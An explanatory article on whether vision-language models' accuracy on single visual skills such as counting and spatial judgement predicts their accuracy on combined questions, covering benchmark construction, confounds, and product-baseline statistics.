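# Compositional generalisation in vision-language models: does accuracy on single skills predict accuracy on combined ones?

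## What it means to combine visual skills

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text and produces text, or a score for how well the two match. Suppose a photograph shows three apples to the left of a box and two to the right. Answering "How many apples are there?" (five) requires counting, and answering "Is there an apple to the left of the box?" (yes) requires judging position. Answering "How many apples are to the left of the box?" (three) requires both. A person who can count apples and tell left from right needs no new skill to answer the third question, but a VLM may answer the first two correctly and then answer "five" to the third.

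Researchers usually discuss such failures in terms of compositional generalisation, which strictly means success on new combinations of parts that a model learned separately or in other combinations. Much of this research measures something looser, which affects what one can conclude from a wrong answer.

### From pixels to an answer

Most VLMs that answer in text have three parts: an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder cuts the picture into small squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a vector, a list of numbers (Vo, *From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). It then passes the vectors through a transformer, a type of network in which each position can draw on information from the others. The resulting vectors, called "visual tokens", contain both local detail and some information about the wider scene. With 16 by 16 pixel squares, a photograph of 448 by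 448 pixels yields 28 × 28 = 784 visual tokens.

The connector converts these vectors into a form the language model can take in. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL, a family of openly released models, uses a small two-layer network to compress each block of four neighbouring vectors into one, so 784 vectors would become 196. In the preceding version, Qwen2.5-VL, the vectors then join the language model's context like the tokens of any text (a token is a word or a piece of one), as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes.

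The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the image, the question and whatever it has written so far:

p(answer | image, question) = p(t₁ | image, question) × p(t₂ | t₁, image, question) × …

To answer the composite question about the apples correctly, the model must give "three" a higher probability than "five". If it answers immediately, the network must find the box, sort the apples by side and count one group before producing the first word. If it first writes a chain of thought (intermediate reasoning text), it can do some of that work in the text. Either way, any division of labour inside the network arose in training, since nobody built in connected units for counting and position.

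Contrastive models such as OpenAI's CLIP score how well a text matches an image and don't generate text. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Each reduces its input to a single vector, and the score is the similarity between the two vectors. Training raises the score for an image and its own caption and lowers it for mismatched pairs. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, describes a training set of 400 million image-text pairs. Because CLIP can't answer a question such as "How many apples are there?", a tester has to write candidate captions, such as "three apples to the left of a box" and "five apples to the left of a box", and see which scores higher.

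The two families are related, though. LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open VLM, connects a CLIP encoder directly to a language model, as *Counting Circuits* (2026) explains, and the encoder in Qwen2.5-VL went through a CLIP-style stage before its developers trained all the parts together. If contrastive training never rewarded an encoder for keeping some detail of the layout, the language model may receive little information about that detail. Later joint training can recover some of what was lost. Developers have also moved towards mixing media more thoroughly in training. Qwen3.5 was trained natively on interleaved text, images and video, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), though it still has a vision encoder.

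### What counts as one skill

*Uncovering Separable and Composable Skill Mechanisms in Vision-Language Models* (Li and Li, 2026) defines a skill as "a unit of computational capability that serves a single purpose" and that can combine with others. In practice, a skill is one operation that a question requires, such as counting, judging position or comparing sizes. Li and Li label each question with the skills it requires. A single-skill question needs one skill beyond recognising the objects, while a composite question needs two or more together.

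The words "beyond recognising the objects" matter because tasks can be divided into skills more or less finely. In *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities*, Ontalvilla, Ormazabal and Azkune (2025) divide them more finely than Li and Li do. They treat counting as a visual skill (finding each object) followed by a textual one (counting the entries in the resulting list). Under their scheme, "how many apples are there?" is already a composite question, and adding the box makes it a composite of at least three skills. Neither scheme is wrong, but any figure for how much worse a model does on composite questions depends on how the skills were divided.

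A composite question may also require a different amount of each skill than questions that test one skill alone. In an image with five apples, a model can answer "Is there an apple to the left of the box?" by finding one apple there, but to answer "How many apples are to the left of the box?" it must judge the position of all five correctly.

### Using skills together, and meeting new combinations

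A model can fail the composite question because it has both skills but does not use them together. It can also fail because its training never paired those skills and what it learned does not carry over to the new pairing. Compositional generalisation concerns only unfamiliar pairings. Ke, Hsu and colleagues (2025) call it "systematic generalisation" in *Explain Before You Answer*, a survey of compositional visual reasoning, and explicitly state the same condition, that the elements are familiar but the model was not directly exposed to their configuration in training.

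Using visual skills together is a different ability from generalising to new combinations of them. Suppose a model's training included thousands of questions of the form "how many X are to the left of the Y?". A correct answer to another such question shows that the model can use counting and position together, but not that it can handle new combinations. Nor would the novelty of the combination explain a wrong answer, since the model has trained on it. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) examines this kind of failure. It distinguishes recognition, which supplies the pieces of a decision, from integration, which determines whether those pieces jointly support what the model does. The distinction applies however familiar the combination is.

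Ontalvilla and colleagues define skill composition as combining learned skills "in novel ways that are not encountered during training", a definition taken from research on text models. Their test, however, doesn't check whether a combination is new to the model. It measures whether a model does better when a task is split into two calls, one for each skill, with the output of the first fed into the second. When they tested models on written problems rendered as images, the Molmo and Qwen2.5-VL families lost much less than the others from having to do everything in one call. The researchers found that Molmo's training data included maths problems in images, and that Qwen2.5-VL's included invoices, forms and tables. These models' good results may therefore owe more to practice than to a general ability to combine skills.

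They could make that check because they used only open models with documented training. They excluded closed models because an outsider cannot tell which skills, let alone which combinations, the developer trained. Documentation does not solve the problem either. Qwen3-VL's pretraining ran to more than two trillion tokens, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* mentions both counting tasks and relational labels such as "the cup to the left of the laptop". A description at that level does not show whether the data also included questions about how many cups were to the left of the laptop. According to Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, this has led testers, who once kept a test set separate and assumed it was clean, to suspect leakage and try to measure its extent.

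Evidence from text models suggests that prior exposure can inflate scores. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) reports that when researchers replaced the words in a compositionality test with words that pretraining had not covered, the scores of pretrained models dropped drastically, but those of models trained from scratch did not.

When a model's training data is public, researchers can count how often objects appear in it. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) took 945 nouns from two standard sets of captioned photographs and searched the training data of various CLIP models for each one. They counted an object as present only if it appeared in the caption and an image tagger found it in the picture. They kept test examples whose objects had each occurred in training but never all in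 the same training example. The models found the right image for a caption about as well with these new combinations as with familiar ones, but were slightly worse with the new combinations at finding the right caption for an image.

This success counts against the claim that VLMs cannot generalise to new combinations, but the test is lenient. When a picture has three or more objects, some pairs of them may well have occurred together before. More importantly, a model can find a picture containing an apple and a box without working out how the two are related. A search engine could look for apples and then filter for boxes, which is how Wiedemer and colleagues motivate their prediction formula. They warn that harder cases, such as assigning the right attributes to each of several objects, may behave less predictably.

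Failure on new combinations is easier to interpret than success. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) acknowledges that its pretrained models may already have seen some of the supposedly new combinations, but finds that they still do much worse on those than on a random sample of the data. Leaked examples would normally help a model, so they are always a possible explanation for a high score but an unlikely one for a low score.

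### Where the question comes from

The underlying idea is a claim about language called the principle of compositionality. In the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), a complex expression's meaning "is determined by its structure and the meanings of its constituents". Structure matters because "the apple is left of the box" and "the box is left of the apple" have the same words but different meanings. Gottlob Frege's artificial language for logic, from the late nineteenth century, was a milestone in making the idea precise. Philosophers defend the principle partly because it would explain why people understand sentences they have never met before (productivity), and why those who understand one sentence can usually understand others made by rearranging its parts (systematicity).

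In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used systematicity to argue about neural networks. They pointed out that any native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book might be able to say only one of these, since any page can be learned without the rest. Native speakers can always say both, so their knowledge must have parts that recur from sentence to sentence. Fodor and Pylyshyn made the same argument about thought and concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network, the neural network of their day, except perhaps at the level of its hardware. They extended the argument to pictures, writing that it would be very odd to find an animal that could learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn to pick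 the one with the triangle larger than the square.

Three decades later, Lake and Baroni (2017) addressed the dispute with an experiment in *Generalization without Systematicity*. Their data set, SCAN, consists of 20,910 commands such as "jump around right" or "walk left twice", each paired with the sequence of actions that carries it out. They trained recurrent networks, which read a command word by word and then output the actions, on part of the set and tested them on the rest. Accuracy depended heavily on which commands they withheld. The network that did best overall got 99.7% right when they withheld a random fifth of the commands. The same design got 0.08% right when training included "jump" only by itself, alongside every combination of the other verbs, and the test used commands such as "jump twice".

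Yet when they did the same with "turn left", it reached 90.0%. The difference seems to lie in the outputs. The left-turn action is also part of the output for "walk left" and many other commands, so the network had plenty of practice at fitting it into longer sequences, while the jump action occurred only after the bare command. Adding a few combined commands to the training also helped. The network that did best on the "jump" test, at 1.2%, rose to 38.3% after training on eight combined "jump" commands and to 88.4% after 32. A claim that a model does or does not generalise to new combinations is therefore hard to interpret without knowing exactly what the training left out.

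A network that meets a word only in isolation may have little reason to treat it as a verb like the others. A follow-up by the same group, which *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) summarises, addressed this by including "jump", "right" and "around" in other combinations and withholding only "jump around right". The networks still did not learn compositionally. This test is closer to the apples example, where counting and position are both well practised. By then, image researchers were working on similar problems with their own test sets, such as CLEVR and GQA.

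Work on large language models drew attention to the other question, whether a model can use two pieces of knowledge together. In 2022 Press and colleagues asked GPT-3 models questions that require combining two facts, and found that the models often gave both facts correctly but still got the combined answer wrong. They called this shortfall the "compositionality gap". Nobody had withheld anything from training, so the test did not show whether the combinations were new to the models. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found the same kind of gap in newer text models on a wider range of tasks, such as finding the birth year of a book's author.

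### Why single-skill scores carry so much weight

Ten skills make 45 pairs and 120 triples. Few people will test them all, so a developer or user might take a model's separate scores for counting and spatial judgement and infer how it will do on a task that needs both. Developers also rely on a similar assumption when they build models. For science and mathematics problems, the Qwen3-VL team describes a divide-and-conquer strategy of developing visual perception and verbal reasoning independently and then integrating them. However, the team also trained the model directly on combined problems, using more than 12 million worked solutions to problems with images.

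In one robotics study, success on single skills was a very poor guide to success on combined ones. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) describes a library of robot skills that did well when tested one at a time. Opening a door worked in 7 of 7 attempts, and picking up an object in 28 of 29. When a software agent chained the same trained skills into household tasks, they stalled. However, the isolated trials began with the robot, the object and the camera close to their positions in a successful demonstration, while each skill in the chain had to start from wherever the previous one ended. The two protocols also judged success differently. Some of the drop is therefore probably due to worse starting positions, which could also lower success when a robot repeats a single skill.

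## How compositional test sets are built

Testing how well a model combines counting with position requires composite questions, comparable single-skill questions, and correct answers to both. The answers are easy to get when a program has drawn the picture, and harder to get for a photograph because someone has to describe what is in it. The four main methods of building test sets balance certainty about the answers against realism in different ways.

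### Rendered scenes and question programs

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) is a test set of 100,000 computer-rendered images and about a million questions. Each image shows three to ten objects. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, small or large, metal or rubber, and one of eight colours, which makes 96 possible kinds. A program chooses the objects and their positions at random, then renders the image. Its list of objects, attributes and positions, called a scene graph, is therefore a complete record of what the image contains.

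Each question is also a small program, which a computer can run on the scene graph to get the answer. Take the question "How many cubes are left of the red sphere?" and a scene with one red sphere, one cylinder and five cubes, one of them red. The cylinder and three of the cubes are left of the sphere. The program is:

`count(filter_shape(cube, relate(left, unique(filter_shape(sphere, filter_color(red, scene())))))))`

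It runs from the innermost bracket outwards:

| Function | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| scene | takes every object | seven objects |
| filter_color (red) | keeps the red ones | the red sphere and the red cube |
| filter_shape (sphere) | keeps the spheres | the red sphere |
| unique | checks that exactly one object remains | the red sphere |
| relate (left) | finds everything left of that object | three cubes and the cylinder |
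| filter_shape (cube) | keeps the cubes | three cubes |
| count | counts them | 3 |

If the scene had two red spheres, the "unique" step would fail and the generator would reject the question as ill-posed. It also rejects questions with an unnecessary part, such as one asking for the colour of "the cube to the right of the sphere" when the scene has only one cube. Programs can also branch. *A Neuro-Symbolic ASP Pipeline for Visual Question Answering* (2022) gives an example of the kind of question *CLEVR* contains: "How many large things are either cyan metallic cylinders or yellow blocks?" The program finds the two sets of objects separately, merges them and counts the result.

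Because the program lists every operation, a tester can pick out questions that need only counting and questions that need both counting and position, and ask both kinds about the same image. The wording is less natural because it comes from templates that the team wrote by hand and crowd workers then rephrased. "Left" also has a fixed geometric definition based on the camera's direction, whereas in ordinary English its meaning can depend on context.

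CLEVR's main weakness is its lack of variety. It has so few kinds of object that a model can memorise all the combinations, as *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) argues. According to *DDRprog* (2018), new model designs quickly solved CLEVR, some without using its programs. Those models had trained on CLEVR's own questions, so their success shows little about how they handle new combinations, which a variant called CLEVR-CoGenT tests.

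### Scene graphs of real photographs

Hudson and Manning adapted the method to 113,018 photographs. They started from scene graphs that people had written for Visual Genome, an earlier collection of annotated pictures. In these graphs each object typically has one to three attributes, such as "white" or "wooden", and relations such as "on" connect the objects.

The annotators had used free-form language, so the team first merged synonyms, fixed typos and removed unnatural links such as "woman in shirt". They also added relations such as "left of" wherever the positions were clear. A program then fitted the contents of each graph into 524 question patterns. Answering "What color is the apple on the white table?" involves selecting the tables, keeping the white one, finding the apple on it and reporting the apple's colour. Replacing a simple phrase with a complex one, such as "the apple to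 the left of the white refrigerator", can make many of the patterns longer.

GQA's graphs, unlike CLEVR's, are incomplete. If a graph lists no apple, the photograph may still contain one that the annotator left out. When a question depended on an object being absent or the only one of its kind, the team also ran object detectors on the photograph to check. GQA has no counting questions, probably because a count taken from an incomplete graph would often be too low. Despite its size, it therefore can't supply the question about apples to the left of a box.

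The question generator lets the tester control the reasoning steps and the mix of answers, but not what the photographers chose to shoot. Some photographs are more crowded than others. Certain objects also usually appear together, so a question that mentions a refrigerator already suggests a kitchen.

### Hand-written questions

People can write questions that could not be generated from existing annotations. For *SPHERE*, Zhang, Ng and colleagues (2024) wrote 2,285 questions about photographs from COCO, a widely used public collection. Some questions test position, counting, distance or size alone. Others test pairs of these skills, such as counting the objects to the left of a person in the picture, from that person's point of view.

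At least two of the researchers checked each question, and they replaced any on which their answers differed. This catches mistakes and ambiguous wording. It may also remove questions that people find hard, which would raise the human score that models are compared with.

When people write test questions by hand, it is difficult to make the single-skill and combined questions differ only in the skills they require. In SPHERE, 172 of the 357 position questions (48%) take the viewpoint of someone or something in the picture, but only 64 of the 169 questions that combine position with counting (38%) do. Most of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested did much worse from this viewpoint than from the camera's. The combined questions therefore have an easier mix of viewpoints, which could make a model look better at combining the two skills than it is.

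### Minimal geometric images

The simplest pictures give the most control. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLMCountBench, a test made from triangles, squares and circles. A short script places outlined shapes of the same size at random on a white canvas of 640 by 480 pixels, without rotation or overlap. Each image contains one, two or three types of shape, with between 1 and 20 of each, and the model has to give the number of each type. In separate experiments, the researchers varied only the colours or only the sizes.

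If a model miscounts these shapes, poor lighting or hidden objects can't be the reason. But a good score might not carry over to photographs, where the model must also decide what counts as one object. Adding types of shape also usually increases the total number of shapes, so the images don't hold everything else constant.

### When single-skill and composite questions don't match

These methods can all produce a misleading composition gap, which is the amount by which composite accuracy falls below a stated baseline. This often happens because the composite questions come with harder images. In VLMCountBench, an image with one type of shape has at most 20 shapes, while an image with three types can have 60. A model may do worse on the second simply because it is crowded. However, the benchmark also gives partial credit, with a third of a mark for getting one count out of three right, so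 scores are higher than they would be if a model had to get all three right.

Keeping the total number of objects constant doesn't fix this, because each type then has fewer members and is easier to count. The tester needs two comparisons. Suppose the composite image has 12 triangles and 8 circles. Comparing it with an image of 12 triangles shows the effect of adding the circles, and comparing it with an image of 20 triangles shows whether 20 objects of one type are just as hard to count.

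Composite questions can also be easier than single-skill ones. If a picture shows five apples, three of them to the left of a box, then "How many apples are to the left of the box?" has a smaller answer than "How many apples are there?" Using a second picture with only three apples for the plain counting question makes the counts equal.

SPHERE's questions about size have a different problem. The single-skill questions compare objects at about the same distance from the camera, so a model can answer by comparing how large they look in the picture. The questions that combine distance and size require the model to account for distant objects looking smaller. A model that only compares apparent sizes will fail these because it can't judge real size, rather than because it can't combine two skills it already has.

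When a test asks several questions about one image, differences between images can't explain why a model gets some right and others wrong. Hudson and Manning used questions about the same image whose answers follow from each other. For example, if there is a red apple to the left of the white plate, the plate must be to the right of the apple. For each question a model answered correctly, they checked its answers to the related ones. The best model they tested got nearly one in five of the related questions wrong, compared with fewer than one in fifty for people.

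Human scores also help show whether composite questions are harder for reasons unrelated to combining skills. In SPHERE, people scored 90.4% on position, 98.0% on counting and 95.6% on the two combined. The combined questions were evidently not unusually confusing for people, although a picture that is easy for a person may still be hard for a model. VLMCountBench reports no human score, but one would be useful because people might well lose count of 60 scattered shapes. The way testers calculate the human score also matters. Johnson and colleagues took the majority answer of three people, and Hudson and Manning took the majority of five. Using a majority removes many individual slips, a correction that is not applied to a model that answers only once.

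Answer formats distort comparisons in a more predictable way. SPHERE's position questions usually offer two options, so guessing gets 50%, but its counting questions, alone or combined with position, are open-ended. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE*, a test of counting and spatial relations, likewise ask for one of six words in relation questions and for a number in the others. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance g of guessing right. Its accuracy is

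a = k + (1 − k)g, which gives k = (a − g) / (1 − g).

If a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, a score of 80% on two-option questions means that it knows 60% of the answers and guesses half of the rest correctly. If the model scores 60% on open-ended composite questions, where lucky guesses are rarer, the 20-point drop may be entirely due to the format. Models rarely fit this assumption exactly, so it is better to use the same format for all the questions.

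### Shortcuts in the questions

A model can often do much better than random guessing without seeing the image. Most tables are wooden, for example, so "wooden" is a good answer to a question about what a table is made of. Hudson and Manning removed some of the questions with the most common answers in each group, which helped reduce the total from 22 million questions to 1.7 million. They chose to keep the answers in the same order of frequency. A network that saw only the remaining questions still got 41% of them right.

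That figure hides large differences between types of question. On questions about an object's existence, the text-only network got 74% and the best model with access to the images got 81%. On questions about relations, they got 33% and 46%. The best model scored 35 points lower on relations than on existence, but access to the images added about 13 points on relations and only 7 on existence.

Counting is particularly hard to balance. CLEVR's generator aims to make all the answers to a type of question equally common, but a scene has at most ten objects and most counting questions cover only some of them, so small numbers are the most common answers. The text-only network got 42% of the counting questions right, and the best model given the images got only 52%.

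In both studies the text-only network had trained on the test set's questions, so its score shows what patterns a model could learn from them. With a ready-made VLM, a tester can also withhold the image to see what the model guesses from general knowledge. Zhang and colleagues report the accuracy of random guessing but no text-only score. One of SPHERE's reasoning questions asks whether a child could be hiding behind a fire hydrant or behind a tree, which most people could answer without the picture. Sarkar, Yu and Idris (2025), in *Reasoning in Computer Vision*, still list language-based shortcuts among the open challenges for newer models, and Ke and colleagues make a similar complaint about models that answer without intermediate steps.

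The wording of a question can reveal its answer. GQA's generator avoids questions such as "What color is the red apple?", but subtler clues can survive. In CLEVR, "yes" and "no" are equally common answers to existence questions, yet the text-only network got 60% of these right. Johnson and colleagues suggest that longer descriptions gave it a clue, since a scene is less likely to contain a large red cube than a red cube. Composite questions tend to have longer descriptions, so they may offer more such clues. The remedy is to ask identically worded questions about several images with different answers. Caption tests need a similar precaution because awkward wording can give away the wrong caption, a problem SugarCrepe was designed to reduce.

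Other questions do require the image, but not all the skills they seem to test. If a question asks how many apples are to the left of a box, and every apple is, a model that ignores the box still gets the count right. Johnson and colleagues looked for such cases by removing steps from each question's program to see whether the answer changed. For questions about an object's attributes, accuracy depended little on the length of the full program, but it fell as the shortest program that gave the same answer grew longer. Counting the steps in the full program therefore overstated how much reasoning a question required.

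They found a similar shortcut for position. A purple cube "in front of" a yellow sphere may be the only purple cube in the front half of the image, in which case a model can find it without locating the sphere. To detect this, they reran each program with "left" meaning the left half of the image, and likewise for the other directions. When they removed the questions whose answers stayed the same, no model did better than the text-only network on counting questions that involve spatial relations.

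### When models choose the questions or have seen them before

Some test makers judge a question's difficulty by whether models answer it correctly. Liu and colleagues built a small version of MIRAGE from 50 questions: 10 that a small and a large Qwen2.5-VL model both answered correctly, 10 that only the large one did, and 30 that both got wrong. If each task followed this recipe, the large model would be expected to score about 40% on every task, whatever its actual strengths. It scored exactly 40% on both counting and counting with relations, compared with 56.6% and 36.9% on the full benchmark, so the selection removed a gap of almost 20 points. On relations alone it scored 58% on the small version, so the selection did not determine every score. Liu and colleagues still recommend the small version as a proxy for the full benchmark, and they tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models only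 on that version.

*MMCOMPOSITION* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a test with 4,342 questions, graded difficulty by how many of six models answered each question correctly, then adjusted the share of questions at each level. Choosing harder questions mainly for the composite categories can create a gap between single-skill and combined-skill accuracy, while giving every category the same mix of difficulty can hide one. Selecting questions by model results also puts the six models at a disadvantage against models that had no part in the selection, since some of the "hardest" questions are ones that the six happened to get wrong. Grading difficulty by features of the picture, such as the number of objects and how much of each is visible, is safer. Testers who do use models should also report results for the unselected questions and exclude those models from the comparison.

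Models may already have trained on test images that come from public datasets. MMComposition draws on older sources, including CLEVR, GQA and Visual Genome. Zhang and colleagues chose COCO partly because models had probably trained on similar pictures, so unfamiliar images would not explain poor results. But familiarity may help more with some questions than with others. COCO's labels record the objects in each picture, so a model that trained on them might have memorised how many there are without learning how many are left of the box. This would inflate the single-skill score and create a gap between it and the composite score. Training on the composite questions themselves would have the opposite effect.

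Hudson and Manning put all the questions about each image in either the training set or the test set, never both. They also commissioned 5,000 new scene graphs for the test and did not publish them. These precautions protect against leaks within a data set, but a model may still have trained on the photographs elsewhere. To prevent this, testers need to use new photographs or newly rendered scenes and keep them private until testing is over.

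### A checklist for measuring a composition gap

A fair test should meet these conditions:

1. The single-skill and composite questions use the same images, with extra images where needed to match the size of the counts and the crowding.
2. The single-skill questions cover everything that the composite question requires, including position for every object the model has to count.
3. Ignoring either skill, or judging position by the halves of the picture, gives a wrong answer.
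4. The answer formats match, or the tester corrects for guessing.
5. The tester reports a text-only score for each type of question.
6. The wording is the same whatever the answer is.
7. People who did not write the questions answer all of them, and the tester reports their scores by type.
8. No model under test has influenced the choice of questions.
9. The images are new and unpublished.

In an invented test item, a photograph shows five mugs of different colours in a row, with a kettle between the fourth and fifth from the left. The composite question is "How many mugs are to the left of the kettle in this picture?", and the answer is four. The first draft of the item also has two single-skill questions, "How many mugs are there?" and "Is there a mug to the left of the kettle?"

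The draft fails the second condition because a model can answer the position question by finding one mug. A better version asks about each mug in turn, as in "Is the red mug to the left or the right of the kettle?", and gives credit only if all five answers are right. This also rules out most lucky guesses, since random answers have a 1 in 32 chance of all being right. For counting, the tester keeps the question about all five mugs and adds a photograph of four mugs, so that one simple counting question has the same answer as the composite question.

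Next, the tester moves the kettle along the row and takes three more photographs, with one, two and three mugs to its left. The same question now has four different answers, each equally common, so a model that can't see the picture should get about 25%. The total is always five, so a model that ignores the kettle and counts every mug is always wrong. If the left half of each picture contains two mugs, however, a model could get the right answer by counting that half in the photograph where the answer is two. The tester therefore shifts the camera for that photograph until the left half contains three. Each new photograph also needs a matching picture to test plain counting, with one, two or three mugs in total.

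The tester then shows the photographs to several people. If they disagree about a mug that is partly behind the kettle, the tester moves it and takes the picture again. The photographs stay private, and no model sees them before the set is final. One row of mugs is too little evidence, so the tester would need a few hundred such sets with different objects and layouts. The tester could then count how often a model gets the total right and locates every mug correctly but still gives the wrong number of mugs to the left of the kettle.

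## What single-skill scores lead us to expect

Suppose a tester builds a few hundred of these matched sets, and a model gets 80% of the counting questions and 70% of the position questions right. If it then scores 56% on the composite questions, it may seem to be bad at combining the two skills. But 56% is what one would expect if combining them cost nothing. Out of 100 composite questions, the model would count correctly on about 80, and it would also judge position correctly on 70% of those 80, which is 56. This figure is the product baseline. For single-skill accuracies a and b it is

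expected composite accuracy = a × b = 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) used this baseline to test text models on school maths. They chained problems in pairs, so that the answer to the first became a number in the second, and subtracted the product of a model's accuracies on the separate problems from its accuracy on the pairs. If a model scores 80% and 70% on the separate problems and 50% on the pairs, it falls 6 points short of the product, 56%. It falls 25 points short of the average, 75%, but 19 of those points are the difference between the average and the product.

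The product of the single-skill accuracies is the right expectation only if the model is as accurate on each part within the composite question as it is on that part alone, and if success on one part does not change the chance of success on the other. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states both assumptions and warns that taking the parts from different subjects guarantees neither. Hosseini and colleagues found that the first assumption often fails. Several models solved the first problem of a pair less often when a second problem followed it, even though the first did not depend on the second. A longer question can therefore lower the composite score before the model has to combine the parts.

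### When errors fall on the same questions

The second assumption, independence, fails if the same photographs make both skills go wrong. In the example, the model miscounts on 20 questions in 100 and misjudges position on 30. How many questions it gets entirely right depends on how far those errors overlap:

| Overlap between errors | Both right | Only counting right | Only position right | Both wrong |
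|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| As expected by chance | 56 | 24 | 14 | 6 |
| As much as possible | 70 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

If combining costs nothing and the model has no other way to get the answer, its composite accuracy must lie between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b), here 50% and 70%. The position within that range depends on the correlation between the two skills' successes, ρ:

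share with both right = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

A correlation of 0.3 would raise the expected score from 56% to about 61.5%. Some positive correlation seems likely, since a dim or crowded photograph makes both counting and judging position harder.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that a language model's reasoning steps went wrong 8.9% of the time after an error but 3.1% of the time after a correct step. If the total number of errors stays the same, more attempts have no errors when the errors are clustered like this.

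To check for overlap, researchers can ask both single-skill questions about every item. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this for text questions that combine common sense with arithmetic, such as working out which tools in a garage are electrical and then how many there are. For all 16 models in the main results, the share of items with both parts right was within about two percentage points of the product of the two single-skill accuracies. Independence was a good approximation for these questions, but they had no shared picture that could make both parts hard at once.

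Overlap can also hide a drop in accuracy. If a model gets both parts right on 65% of questions but scores 56% on the composites, it matches the product baseline exactly, even though it scores 9 points lower than its accuracy on the parts would allow.

A composite score below the lower limit is stronger evidence that combining the skills is itself difficult. Suppose the model scores 42%. It got both parts right on at least 50 of the 100 questions, so on at least 8 of them it got both parts right and the whole wrong. Overlap between the single-skill errors can't explain this, so something else made the composite questions harder. It could be the combining, but it could also be longer wording or a less familiar answer format. If the single-skill scores come from different questions, the low score could also be due to chance, since a model whose true composite accuracy is 50% will score 42% or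 less on 100 questions about 7% of the time. The limit also becomes less useful as skills are added, falling to 40% for three skills at 80% each and to zero for five.

A model can also score above the upper limit, which means it is getting some composites right without getting all the parts right. Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, asked text models about the distance, direction and borders of districts in the UK, and found that the models did better on combined questions than on single ones. The format may explain some of this. If the question is which of three districts is both close to a place and west of it, a model that can rule out two of them by distance doesn't need to know the direction.

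### Lucky guesses

The product baseline is especially sensitive to guessing. If the position questions in the example have two options, the earlier correction for blind guessing brings the model's 70% down to 40%:

(0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

If the counting questions are open-ended, their 80% needs little correction for guessing. The baseline for open-ended composites is then 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%, and the limits are 20% and 40%. The score of 42% is therefore slightly better than perfect combining would produce, although against the uncorrected baseline of 56% it looked like clear evidence that combining skills lowers accuracy.

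The composite questions may also have two options, as in "Are there three apples to the left of the box, yes or no?" The tester then has to add the lucky guesses back. The model can answer 32% of the questions without guessing and should guess correctly on half of the other 68%, so its expected score is 66%. The same two skills therefore give an expected score of 32% or 66%, depending only on the format of the composite question.

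The correction works badly for models that do not guess blindly. A model that consistently confuses left and right scores below 50%, and the formula then gives a negative share. Radouane and colleagues checked more directly by pairing each question with its opposite, such as "Is X east of Y?" and "Is X west of Y?", and also counting how often a model got both right. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, got 49% of the yes/no questions right but only 0.3% of the pairs, so it must have been giving the same answer to almost every question and its opposite. Because the 49% came from this habit rather than from skill, multiplying it by another score would not give a sound estimate of combined accuracy.

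### Using one skill many times

Counting the apples to the left of a box takes a separate position judgement for each apple, so small error rates add up. Suppose a model makes this judgement correctly 95% of the time, and never makes a mistake in adding up. If there are eight apples and its errors are independent, it gets all of them right with a probability of

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66.

A tester who multiplied the position score by the perfect counting score would expect 95% on the composite task and might blame the 29-point shortfall on a failure to combine skills. At 99% per apple, the model would judge all eight correctly 92% of the time, so raising the single-skill score by 4 points would raise the composite score by 26.

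However, the question asks only for the total, so errors can cancel out. If four apples are on each side and the model misplaces one from each, it still answers "four". Including all such cases raises the expected accuracy from 66% to 69%. A weaker model that judges each apple correctly 80% of the time gets all eight right only 17% of the time but gives the correct total 36% of the time. More than half of its correct totals therefore include mistakes that cancel out. If all eight apples are to the left of the box, errors can't cancel out, because every mistake lowers the count.

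Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, made a general argument of this kind about transformers. If an answer depends on n independent operations, each with an error rate ε, and wrong results combine into the right answer with a probability of at most c, then the chance of a right answer is at most

c + (1 − c)(1 − ε)ⁿ.

In the example with four apples on each side and 95% accuracy, c is about 9%, which gives the 69% above. Dziri and colleagues focused on tasks where c is close to zero, so accuracy falls exponentially towards zero as n grows. This is less true of counts, because many different sets of mistakes lead to the same total. Even in their multiplication experiments, when a model correctly multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, its working contained at least one error 82.3% of the time, which they attribute to memorised answers.

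### Sudden gains and compounding errors

Multiplying the probabilities of single skills also affects how composite ability appears to develop during training. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) imagine a network that has a fixed chance p of acquiring each skill at every training step and never forgets one. The probability that it has all n skills by step t is (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ. With p = 0.1 and three skills, the chance that it has any particular skill is 65% at step 10, 88% at step 20 and 96% at step 30, while the chance that it has all three is 28%, 68% and 88%. The composite score starts far behind and then catches up quickly, even though combining the skills adds no difficulty at any step.

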